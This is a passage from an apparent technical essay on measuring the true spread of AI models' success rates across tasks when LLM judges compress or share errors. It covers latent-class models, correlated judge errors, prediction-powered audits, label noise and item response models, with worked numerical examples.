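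To work out the spread, we need the components before averaging. The published shares appear to refer to an average over all three judges. If so, the judge-by-response component before averaging is about 2.4 times the response component (3 × 16.7/20.8), and most of the persistent differences in a single judge's scores for responses in the same category would be specific to that judge.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

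Variance components can't reveal the slope that the judges share. Latent-class models seem to get around this, because they estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity from the verdicts alone. The best-known model comes from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. The usual way to fit it starts with the majority vote on each attempt and calculates each judge's error rates as if those votes were correct. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each attempt is to be a success, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

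The model assumes that the judges err independently given the truth. Once we know whether an attempt succeeded, knowing one judge's verdict must not help us predict another's.

With three judges, the same assumption leads to equations that can be solved directly. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give a short proof. Take attempts with a true success rate of T, and let β₁, β₂ and β₃ be the judges' slopes (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Each verdict's difference from that judge's average pass rate is its slope times the difference between the true result and T, plus an independent error. Multiplying these differences for two judges, or for all three, and averaging over attempts gives:

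covariance of judges 1 and 2 = T(1 − T) β₁β₂, and likewise for the other pairs

average triple product = T(1 − T)(1 − 2T) β₁β₂β₃

Squaring the triple product and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes the slopes. The result, r, depends only on T, and T(1 − T) = 1/(r + 4). The sign of the triple product shows whether T is above or below 50%, provided every judge does better than chance. For example, three judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 each have a slope of 0.6. If the true rate is 30%, the covariances are 0.0756 and the triple product is 0.0181. Then r is about 0.76 and T(1 − T) is about 0.21, which means T is 30% or 70%. The triple product is positive, so T is 30%, and no labels were needed to find it.

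Two judges aren't enough, because they provide three numbers for five unknowns. Three judges provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves none to test the independence assumption. The equations can return plausible answers even when that assumption is false.

A single task rarely has enough attempts for a stable triple product, so an evaluator would pool tasks. But pooling can break the assumption that the judges err independently. If all three judges are more lenient on chemistry than on history, their mistakes will be correlated in the pooled data even if they are independent within each subject.

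Models for graded scores can also leave in place any compression of the scale that the judges share. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces each judge's full table of error rates with a curve, which needs 5 parameters instead of 25 on a five-point scale. On random samples of 50 news summaries, the resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, compared with 0.529 for Dawid–Skene. These results concern only ranking. The model fixes the standard deviation of true quality at one by convention, then converts its estimates back to the rating scale using the judges' own average scores, which contain any shared compression.

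### Do judges err independently?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often nine models from seven families made the same mistakes. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labeled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

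At that correlation, averaging nine judges still leaves about 46% of the variance of one judge's error, and adding more similar judges would not bring it below 39%.

Judges might make the same mistakes simply because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated independent judges whose error rates varied with how much the human labelers disagreed. The simulated majority vote was right about 94% of the time, but the real one was right only 72% of the time. Shared difficulty explained 7% of that shortfall, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. However, people disagree on many items, and Kohli treats the most common human label as correct, so if the models consistently prefer a defensible minority reading, it counts as shared error.

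More accurate judges may be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on small open-weight models, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The average correlation across all six frontier judges in the study was almost unchanged after adjusting for how hard the small models found each comparison.

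Adding five small judges to the six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. Judges accurate enough to have a slope near one seem least suited to a method that needs independent errors.

### What dependence does to the estimates

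We can see the effect on the spread by returning to the three judges with a slope of 0.6. Suppose the model succeeds on 30% of attempts at one task and 70% at another. On a certain share of attempts, all three judges give the same verdict, right or wrong, as if only one had graded. On the rest they err independently. That share is also the correlation between their errors. Applying the three-judge equations to each task gives:

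| Correlation between judges' errors | Estimated success rates | Estimated gap | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% and 70% | 40 points | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 33% and 67% | 34 points | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 35% and 65% | 31 points | 0.78 |
| 1 | 38% and 62% | 24 points | 1.00 |

The equations treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so the more mistakes the judges share, the more accurate they appear and the less the method corrects their scores. When they share every mistake, the estimates equal the judged rates. The average of the two tasks is again exactly right in every row. Other kinds of dependence can distort the estimates differently.

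Real data show the same false impression of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent-class model that treats repeated verdicts from one judge as independent, and compared its results with human labels for 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The model underestimated the judge's total error rate every time. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers the judge accepted never contained the value from the labels. An evaluator who used these error rates to correct the spread would correct it too little.

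Dependence between judges can also lead to confident mistakes about individual attempts. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three judges in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near certainty, even though it has each judge's correct error rates. Measures of disagreement don't reveal mistakes that all the judges share, because a panel that is unanimously wrong has the same vote entropy, zero, as one that is unanimously right (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026).

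One response is to report a range. Ameur and colleagues let the covariances and the triple product differ from what independence predicts by up to a chosen amount, then keep every success rate that is still possible. In a simulated example with a true rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gives 50.2%, allowing for half of the actual dependence gives 45.7% to 54.7%, and allowing for all of it gives 41.3% to 59.7%. The three judges' verdicts can't determine the allowance, so the evaluator has to choose it from outside evidence, such as human labels on similar work. If every task in a set had its own range 18 points wide, the range for the spread of success rates across tasks could be very wide too.

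### Modeling the dependence

Another response is to replace the independence assumption with a more flexible one that models the dependence between verdicts. Zhang and Martinez give each item its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a distribution whose average depends on whether the answer is truly correct. This adds one parameter, the correlation between repeated verdicts. With this model, 95% intervals for the share of correct answers and the false-acceptance rate contained the true values 90% of the time on the balanced dataset. The method generally needs at least five verdicts per item. It fails completely if repeated verdicts are always identical, and estimation becomes difficult as the correlation approaches one.

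Balasubramanian and colleagues give each pair of judges a parameter for their tendency to vote together, which can depend on whether the attempt truly succeeded. This improved on the standard methods for labeling relevance, toxicity and summaries. It also lets agreement serve as evidence. In one of their examples, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth, but the judges tend to vote alike only when the true label is positive. With enough judges, how lopsided the vote is identifies the label almost perfectly, even though the majority's answer is uninformative. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without any restriction on how judges' errors depend on one another, we can obtain only bounds.

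Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure the shared error with the help of anchors, which are outside reference scores such as human ratings. Earlier methods assumed that the anchors don't share the judges' errors. This one allows them to. It models each judge's score as true quality plus an error common to all judges plus independent noise, and each anchor's score as true quality plus some multiple of the same common error plus noise. With at least two judges and two anchors:

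true variance = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

K is the covariance between two judges, P is the covariance between the two anchors, and M₁ and M₂ are the covariances between the judges and each anchor.

The formula's estimate of the spread depends heavily on two assumptions, that every judge has a slope of one and that the common error is unrelated to true quality. Suppose the judges instead have the running example's slope of 0.6 and a common error of 8 points that is unrelated to the true rates, and both anchors are perfect. Then K is 208, P is 400 and both M's are 240. The formula gives a true variance of 200, or a spread of 14 points instead of 20, and counts half of the variance in the perfect anchors as error.

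Sunkavalli provides tests for deciding whether to use the method. The first checks whether all pairs of judges have similar covariances, as the model implies. Both real panels in the paper failed it. The covariances of three people rating 431 stories had an unevenness of 0.59, above the limit of 0.25. For six language models grading 499 answers to math and science questions, the unevenness was 0.18, above the limit of 0.06. For each one-unit increase in known quality, the six models' scores rose by between 0.32 and 0.87, but the method requires every judge's score to rise by one. Sunkavalli concludes that no real panel has yet qualified for the method.

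Passing the tests wouldn't prove that the assumptions hold. In the example with a slope of 0.6, all pairs of judges have the same covariance, so the first test would find nothing wrong. The tests also can't detect a bias that affects all judges and anchors equally. For example, if people and language models both favor confident prose, the method counts the effect of that bias on the scores as quality.

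## How can trusted labels recover the true spread?

An evaluator can't measure the compression that judges share from their verdicts alone, however many judges there are. Trusted labels make this possible because the evaluator can compare the judged scores with the true ones. These labels are expensive, so the evaluator has to work out how few are enough and which attempts to label.

### Auditing two attempts per task

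To audit an attempt is to get a trusted label for it. The simplest design ignores the judge. The evaluator picks two attempts at random on each task and has experts mark each as a success or a failure. If the true success rate on a task is T, both attempts succeed with probability T², so the share of tasks with two successes estimates the average of T². Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the two labels, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then, across tasks:

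Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = average of T² − (average of T)² = Var(T)

In the running example, both attempts succeed on 29% of tasks. If every task had a true success rate of 50%, both would succeed on only 25%. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the true rates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Luck in one attempt is independent of luck in the other, so the evaluator has no repeat noise to subtract. One label per task wouldn't be enough, because single labels that average 50% have a variance of 0.25 no matter how much the true rates vary across tasks.

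The estimate is imprecise, though. With 200 tasks and 400 labels, the covariance has a standard error of about 0.017. A 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.006 to 0.074, which corresponds to a true spread between 8 and 27 points. If the true spread were only 10 points, nearly 30% of audits would give a negative variance estimate. Estimating a 20-point spread with a standard error of one point would take about 3,800 tasks and 7,600 labels.

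Concentrating the labels on fewer tasks makes the estimate of the spread more precise. Eight labeled attempts on a task form 28 pairs, and each pair gives an estimate of T². If the evaluator spends the same 400 labels on eight attempts at each of 50 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of the spread falls from about 4.4 points to 2.9. The other 150 tasks then have no labels, which matters if the evaluator also wants to know where the model is weak.

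### Combining labels with the judge

The judge in the running example has already graded 28 attempts on every task, and those verdicts can be combined with the labels to estimate the true spread. The labels give a slope of 0.60, and dividing the judge's noise-corrected spread of 12 points by that slope gives a true spread of 20 points. With 400 labels, about half of them successes, the slope has a standard error of about 0.04. Including the uncertainty in the 12 points, the estimate of the true spread has a standard error of about 1.9 points. This method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every task. In the earlier example where the judge was more lenient on hard tasks, a pooled correction recovered only 43 of the 60 points between easy and hard tasks.

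Other estimators don't need that assumption. The most general is augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW, which predicts each result from the judge's verdicts and then uses the audits to correct the predictions:

estimated average = average over all cases of [prediction + (A / audit probability) × (label − prediction)]

Here A is 1 if the evaluator audited the case and 0 if not. Suppose an attempt is a success, the prediction is 0.7, and the evaluator audits one attempt in ten. The attempt contributes 0.7 if it isn't audited and 0.7 + 0.3/0.1 = 3.7 if it is, so its average contribution is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1, the true result. The average equals the true result for any other prediction too, as long as the prediction doesn't use the attempt's own label. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

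Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the special case in which every item is equally likely to be audited and the judge's score is the prediction. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a factor λ, which is small when the scores predict the labels poorly.

To get the spread, the evaluator applies the estimator twice. The first time, each case is a single attempt, and the estimator gives the average of T. The second time, each case is a pair of attempts at the same task, labeled 1 only if both succeeded, and the estimator gives the average of T², the mean square. The true variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. Both averages need correcting, because correcting only the mean leaves the spread at 12 points.

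If the evaluator audits every task, correcting each task's rate first uses the judge better. Split the 28 attempts into two halves of 14 and audit one attempt at random in each half. For each half, calculate:

corrected rate = label + λ × (judged pass rate in that half − judge's verdict on the audited attempt)

The term in brackets averages zero on every task, because the audited attempt is chosen at random from that half. Each corrected rate is therefore right on average for its task, even if the judge is lenient on some tasks and strict on others. The two halves share no attempts, so the covariance between their corrected rates across tasks equals the true variance. With λ near 0.6, the standard error of the spread in the running example is about 3.2 points.

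| Use of 400 labels | Standard error of the spread | Needs equal error rates on every task? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, 2 attempts on each of 200 tasks | 4.4 points | No |
| Labels alone, 8 attempts on each of 50 tasks | 2.9 points | No |
| Labels and judge, each half corrected | 3.2 points | No |
| Judge's spread divided by the estimated slope | 1.9 points | Yes |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the tasks are a sample from a larger set and that the true rates have a smooth, symmetric distribution. An evaluator can calculate the third and fourth estimates from the same labels. If the two estimates differ greatly, the judge's error rates probably vary between tasks. With 400 labels, however, this check would detect only a large difference.

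### What the published guarantees cover

Most published results on these estimators concern averages. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare PPI with the Rogan–Gladen correction for estimating averages such as benchmark scores and win rates. They prove that PPI has smaller variance in large samples, and that for pass-or-fail outcomes the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any estimator can be without further assumptions.

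For the running example, with 400 labeled attempts and a very large number of judged ones, their formulas give the estimated average success rate a standard error of 3.2 points with Rogan–Gladen, 2.5 with the labels alone, 2.2 with PPI and 2.0 with PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is therefore less precise for the average than ignoring the judge. But dividing by the slope is the most precise method in the table for the spread, provided its assumption holds, so a recommendation based on averages can be wrong for a spread.

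The mean square is an average, so the proof that AIPW is unbiased applies to it too. Squaring an estimated mean gives a slightly too large result on average, so subtracting it makes the variance slightly too small unless the evaluator corrects for this. The published intervals are only for averages. To get an interval for the spread, the evaluator can resample whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at a task together, and recalculate the spread each time.

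*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) comes closest to this problem because it estimates a separate average for each domain, such as a task type. It corrects each domain's rate with the same kind of formula as for the halves above, then shrinks the results toward the predictions of a regression on domain features. In a test on Microsoft's phi-4 model, with 34 task types and about 27 labels for each, the typical error was 8.2 points with labels alone and 5.9 points with the paper's best method, which used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

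Shrinkage pulls these final estimates together, so their spread can't be used as an estimate of the true spread. The model's parameter for the variance between domains covers only the differences that the regression leaves unexplained. To estimate the true spread from it, an evaluator would have to add back the variance that the regression explains.

### Why the audit has to be random

AIPW's protection comes from the audit probabilities, which the evaluator sets and therefore knows. In practice, though, evaluators often label the attempts that a user complained about or a filter flagged, and nobody knows the probability that a given attempt would be labeled.

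Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of nonrandom sampling on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated language models' responses from 1 to 100. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analyzed them as if they were random. The estimated average satisfaction was off by about as much as in a typical online opt-in poll. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without reducing the error, so the intervals missed the truth far more often than the nominal 5%. PPI doesn't correct this bias, because the judge's errors on the labeled responses don't represent its errors on the rest.

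This kind of selection can distort a spread even more easily than an average, because the bias may differ between tasks. If users complain about bad code but not about bad poetry, audits based on complaints will underrate the model only on code.

Audit probabilities may differ between attempts as long as the evaluator records them and uses them to weight the labels. Suppose half the tasks have a true rate of 80% and half have a true rate of 20%, and the evaluator audits the harder tasks three times as often. Without weights, the estimated average would be 35% instead of 50%, and the estimated spread would be 26 points instead of 30.

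Evaluators also shouldn't stop an audit just because the interval looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 attempts. The interval contained the true success rate every time in only 54% of the audits. An interval designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

### Where to spend the audits

An audit is most useful where the judge's verdict leaves the result most uncertain. If the judge's verdicts imply a probability m of success, the uncertainty is √(m(1 − m)), and the most efficient way to estimate an average is to audit attempts in proportion to it. Ameur and colleagues estimate these uncertainties from a small random pilot audit, then apply the rule to the remaining attempts, giving each at least a minimum probability of being audited. Lee and colleagues also begin with a pilot of about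 ten successes and ten failures, which they use to decide how many more of each to label.

Auditing hard tasks more often is reasonable, but on its own it rarely improves the estimate much. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, auditing everything at the same rate gave a variance only 7.7% above the best possible. In the earlier example where the judge passed 10% of failures on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, the best allocation puts about 57% of the labels on the hard tasks, which lowers the variance of the estimated gap by about 2% compared with an even split.

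The rule makes a large difference when the behaviour is rare. In the earlier example, a model misbehaves in 0.2% of attempts. If the grader flags 1% of harmless attempts, about 15% of flags are correct, and only about one unflagged attempt in 5,000 is a missed case. Under the rule, auditors check a flagged attempt about 25 times as often as an unflagged one, which cuts the number of labels needed to about a fifth. They still need to check some unflagged attempts to find the cases the grader missed.

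### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any judge can contribute to an estimated average. Suppose the evaluator has unlimited free verdicts from a pass-or-fail judge and some randomly chosen labels. If ρ is the correlation between the verdict and the true result across attempts, the verdicts are worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by:

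1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, the judge is right 80% of the time, but ρ² is 0.375, so using it is equivalent to having at most 1.6 times as many trusted labels.

By their main theorem, ρ² is at most one half when a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it grades succeeds. Such a judge can at best double the value of the labels. The judge is usually no better than the model when the model is newly released and the tasks are as hard to grade as to do. The limit holds for every estimator that is unbiased without further assumptions about the judge.

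A judge's high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that fewer trusted labels are needed. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts, and a judge passes 90% of all attempts at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its average pass rate matches the model's success rate. But its slope is zero because it passes successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts are useless for correction.

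Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on models that were current in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible saving in trusted labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged conversations on MT-Bench, the saving approached a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a verdict increased the saving, though it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

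The limit is higher when grading is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε. For example, a judge that has an answer key and makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of trusted labels needed by up to a factor of 20. For frontier models, tasks with checkable answers therefore need far fewer trusted labels than proofs or essays.

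The theorem concerns averages. The judge helps slightly more with spreads, because the covariance design multiplies two corrected labels, so any noise the judge removes counts twice. In the running example, using the judge's verdicts is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many labels when estimating the spread, compared with 1.6 times as many when estimating the average.

A judge can also be poor at scoring single attempts but good at telling domains apart. In the PRISM study, GPT-5-nano's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with users' ratings of individual responses, but the correlation between domain averages was 0.93. By the formula above, with a correlation of 0.40, adding the judge's scores helps at most as much as having about 19% more labels. The correlation of 0.93 made the judge's domain averages useful in the regression, but it doesn't show that the judge measured the spread correctly,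 because a judge can compress the differences between domains without lowering the correlation.

### Reusing error rates from other models

Evaluators would need even fewer labels if they could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction, unlike PPI, allows this if the labeled and new attempts differ only in their success rate. Ameur and colleagues consider the case where the attempts also differ in kind, so that the judge's error rates change.

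They study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The judge sees only the record of those steps, but its errors may depend on how long the record is, which tools the agent used or how it failed. Suppose the labeled attempts give a sensitivity s₀ and a specificity t₀, while the judge's actual values for agent a are sₐ and tₐ. If θₐ is the agent's true success rate, the corrected rate is off by:

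bias = [θₐ(sₐ − s₀) + (1 − θₐ)(t₀ − tₐ)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

The bias is zero if the error rates match or the two terms happen to cancel. The order of two agents reverses when the difference between their biases exceeds the difference between their true rates.

The formula also works with tasks in place of agents. In the earlier example, it gives the 8.6 points by which the pooled correction overrated the hard tasks. A bias changes the spread only if it varies from task to task.

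Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on a benchmark with four agents, repeated 250 times. Even with exact average error rates for the labeled attempts, the correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points. It never recovered the full ranking of the agents, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. With AIPW and a random audit of each agent's own attempts, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and they say that tests with real agents and live judges are still needed. Although the formula doesn't depend on the benchmark, the size of the failure depends on how they built it.

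Some evidence suggests that real judges' error rates vary enough to matter. Ameur and colleagues quote, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web agents' attempts with expert labels. Three judges had sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of attempts and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer attempts differ in other ways, but a judge with this pattern can exaggerate a spread either way. If true success rates were 60% on tasks with short attempts and 30% on tasks with long ones, the worst of these judges would pass about 50% and 5%, ignoring false positives, so a 30-point gap would look like 45 points.

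One remedy is to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each kind of attempt, but this takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's attempts fell into groups with at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures, and the corrected success rate was off by 19 points on average. With 4,800 labels, 80% of attempts fell into such groups, and the average error was still 8 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's own attempts gave an error of about 2 points.

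### When the trusted labels are wrong too

The analysis so far assumes that the trusted labels are correct, as do Lee and colleagues and Ameur and colleagues. Errors in the labels can make the judge appear to compress differences when it doesn't.

Suppose the label is L = T + U, where U is the label's error, and the judged score is J = T + E as before. The evaluator can't observe the judge's real error E, only the measured error J − L = E − U. If U is unrelated to both T and E, then:

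Cov(J − L, L) = Cov(E − U, T + U) = Cov(E, T) − Var(U)

An error in a label shifts the task's apparent quality and the judge's apparent error in opposite directions. When a label is too high by chance, the task looks better than it is and the judge looks too strict on it, and the reverse happens when a label is too low. So even a faultless judge would seem to overrate weak work and underrate strong work.

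In the running example, label errors with a standard deviation of 6 points have a variance of 36, compared with a true variance of 400. This lowers the measured slope from 0.60 to 0.60 × 400/436, or about 0.55. Dividing the judge's spread of 12 points by this slope gives an estimated spread of about 21.8 points instead of the true 20.

Luck in the labeled attempts has the same effect as experts' mistakes, and it can be much larger. If the evaluator regresses judged pass rates on the share of successes among two labeled attempts per task, the measured slope falls to about 0.17. A second label fixes this, provided its errors are independent of the first one's:

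slope = Cov(J, Y₁) / Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

In this formula, J is the pass rate on the unlabeled attempts. Noise in either label does not lower the covariances on average, so the result is again 0.60.

Bingley and Martinello (2014), in *Measurement error in income and schooling, and the bias of linear estimators*, make this argument about surveys of earnings and income. They matched 1,649 Danish respondents, most aged 50 or over, to their tax records. When they treated the records as the truth, survey error fell by 0.103 for each one-unit rise in log income, a sign of compression.

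They then allowed for random errors in the tax records, which can arise from undeclared second jobs or from investment income earned in one year but received in the next. They did this using other recorded facts, mainly gender and wealth, that are related to true income but presumably not to the errors. Comparing richer and poorer groups averages out the random errors in the records. The estimated relationship between survey error and true income was then +0.018, with a standard error of 0.069. They estimated that errors made up about 11% of the variance in the tax records, enough to account for all of the apparent compression.

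The compression may still be real, because the 95% interval of about −0.12 to +0.15 includes the original −0.103. The first set of comparison variables failed a test, but a smaller set that passed gave nearly the same result.

For years of schooling, the compression only shrank, with the slope of the error going from −0.276 to about −0.18, still clearly different from zero. This estimate assumes that the records from schools and colleges, available for a quarter of respondents, are correct. Bingley and Martinello attribute the difference from the income result to the limits of the scale, since people with the least schooling can only overstate how much they had. Pass-or-fail grades and marks out of seven have the same limits.

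Label noise probably exaggerated the compression in one study of AI graders but didn't create most of it. If a judge's real slope is one, the measured slope equals the share of the labels' variance that is genuine. In that study, the slope for proofs graded without reference material was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so noise could explain all the compression only if 40% to 50% of the variance in the experts' grades were error. That much error is hard to reconcile with experts who were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time on a seven-point scale.

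Label errors can also make the corrected spread too small. If experts sometimes overlook a flaw, their labels compress differences too. Suppose the labels have a slope of 0.9, close to the estimate for human judges of proofs. The judge's slope measured against them is then 0.60/0.9, or 0.67, and the corrected spread is 18 points instead of 20. Auditing two attempts per task also gives 18. Adding a second expert with the same blind spot wouldn't fix this, because the two experts' errors would no longer be independent of the truth or of each other.

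Better labels reduce both problems. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that a model can match human labels more often without matching the truth more often. In their business research tasks, experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on the paper's agreement scale. Repeatedly rewriting the instructions also raised agreement between language models and human labels, by 0.1 to 0.5. Low agreement means that many labels are wrong or that the question has no single answer, even though agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

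### Tasks with more than one defensible rating

In the second case, no single label can be the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings such as whether a comment is toxic, where a careful person may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Evaluators usually make raters choose one, so the result depends partly on how raters break ties, and an LLM judge may break them differently without being wrong.

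Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge that agreed best with human labels by the usual measures performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for such ties. They note that PPI relies on the same kind of labels, so their finding also casts doubt on its results. A random audit can't solve this, because it corrects the judge toward whatever convention the raters followed.

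That convention can determine the spread. Suppose the model's success rate is 50% on half the tasks, where every verdict is clear. On the other half, 30% of attempts clearly succeed, 30% clearly fail and 40% are doubtful. The success rate on those tasks is 30% under a strict convention, 50% if raters split the doubtful cases evenly, and 70% under a lenient one. The spread across all tasks is therefore 10 points under the strict or lenient convention and 0 under the even split, although the model's work is the same in each case.

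Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every rating they consider reasonable. An evaluator can then calculate the spread under both the strict and the lenient convention. If the two conventions make different tasks look weak, as they do here, more labels of the usual kind won't resolve the difference, and someone has to decide what counts as success.

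## Can a statistical model of grader error fill in for missing labels?

When experts can't supply enough labels, an evaluator can instead write an equation for how the grader turns true scores into judged ones, and estimate its unknowns mainly from the judged scores. Psychologists and econometricians have developed several families of such models. Each needs at least one assumption about the grader that can't be tested with the judged scores, and that assumption often determines the estimate of the true spread.

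The compressing and exaggerating judges compared earlier produce identical scores, with a spread of 12 points after noise removal, although the true spread is 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Any method that uses only those scores must give the same answer in both cases.

### Item response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, is:

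log-odds of a correct answer = test taker's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

In their study of short-answer grading, Cong and colleagues treat the language models that grade as test takers and the students' answers as test items. An answer's difficulty is how hard it is to grade. A further term lets each model do better or worse than usual on all the answers to a particular question. The method shows where graders fail, but it needs an expert label for every answer to establish which grades were correct. It also gives the chance of a mistake but not whether the mistake raises or lowers the score, and that direction affects the spread. An evaluator without labels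 would have to treat the correct grades as unknowns too, which leads back to latent-class models and their assumption that graders err independently.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, reverse the roles. The work being graded takes the place of the test taker, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. They had seven language models rate summaries, dialogue, answers and images with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. The chance that the judge gives a piece of work at least k points under prompt version p is:

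P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β)))

Here θ is the quality of the work, β is the quality at which a rating of k or more has a 50% chance, and α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Each of the four prompt versions has its own α, and its own β for each rating, but θ is the same across versions. This part of the method needs no human ratings.

Choi and colleagues describe θ as "latent genuine quality", but their model's θ captures whatever stays consistent in a judge's scores across the four prompt versions. A judge that favors confident prose will still favor it when the prompt contains a typo, so θ includes the judge's persistent error. The image results show how much this can matter. Reliability, the share of variance in the estimates that isn't due to estimation uncertainty, was between 0.80 and 0.96 on images, higher overall than on text, yet the judges' ratings had close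 to zero correlation with people's.

The model can't estimate the spread of θ either. Doubling every θ and β and halving every α leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged, so Choi and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that θ has a standard deviation of one. In a straight-line version of the model, α is then the slope multiplied by the true spread, and only this product can be estimated from the ratings. It is 12 for both the compressing judge (0.6 × 20) and the exaggerating one (1.2 × 10).

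This affects how to read the paper's comparison of judges with people, which takes the gap in θ between work given the highest rating and work given the lowest, and divides the judge's gap by the human one. The ratios run from 0.86 to 4.40 and are nearly all above one, which the paper interprets as judges perceiving quality differences more broadly than people do. But if both θ scales have a standard deviation of one, a judge that rarely uses the ends of the rating scale will also get a high ratio. Suppose people give the top and bottom ratings to 20% of the work each, and the judge gives them to only 4% each. If the ratings follow θ closely, the human gap is about 2.6, the judge's is about 4.1, and the ratio is 1.6, even though the judge's ratings vary less than people's.

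Choi and colleagues think that rescaling the ratings may fix part of the mismatch for text. They say it won't help for images, because the judges seem to be rating something else. The evaluator needs human ratings to find out which case applies and how far to rescale.

### Severity and inconsistency

Rater models add the grader's own habits to the equation. The many-facet model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s for essays and other work with several raters, is:

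log-odds of grade k over grade k − 1 = quality − task difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

Modeling each judge's severity is useful when different judges grade different tasks, as in the rotation scheme discussed earlier. If the judges overlap on enough tasks, the model can separate the effect of a strict judge from that of a hard task. It estimates severity only relative to the other judges, usually by setting the average to zero. If every judge is lenient, the panel therefore looks neutral, but this doesn't distort the differences in severity between judges.

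The hierarchical rater model, which Richard Patz, Brian Junker and colleagues published in 2002, adds inconsistency. If the ideal grade is g, the chance that a rater gives grade k is proportional to:

exp(−(k − g − φ)² / (2ψ²))

The rater's leniency is φ, and a larger ψ means a less consistent rater. Under this equation, away from the ends of the scale, the typical grade rises by one point for each point the ideal grade rises. The equation therefore fits a judge that adds one point to everything, but not the proof grader described earlier, which gave worthless proofs about 3 points out of 7 and perfect ones about 7.

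Giving each judge its own slope helps only with comparisons between judges. Three judges with slopes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and a true spread of 20 points produce the same covariances as judges with slopes of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 and a true spread of 10. We can tell from the data that the third judge's slope is 2.25 times the first's, but not whether either judge compresses the true differences.

### Several measurements and one fixed feature

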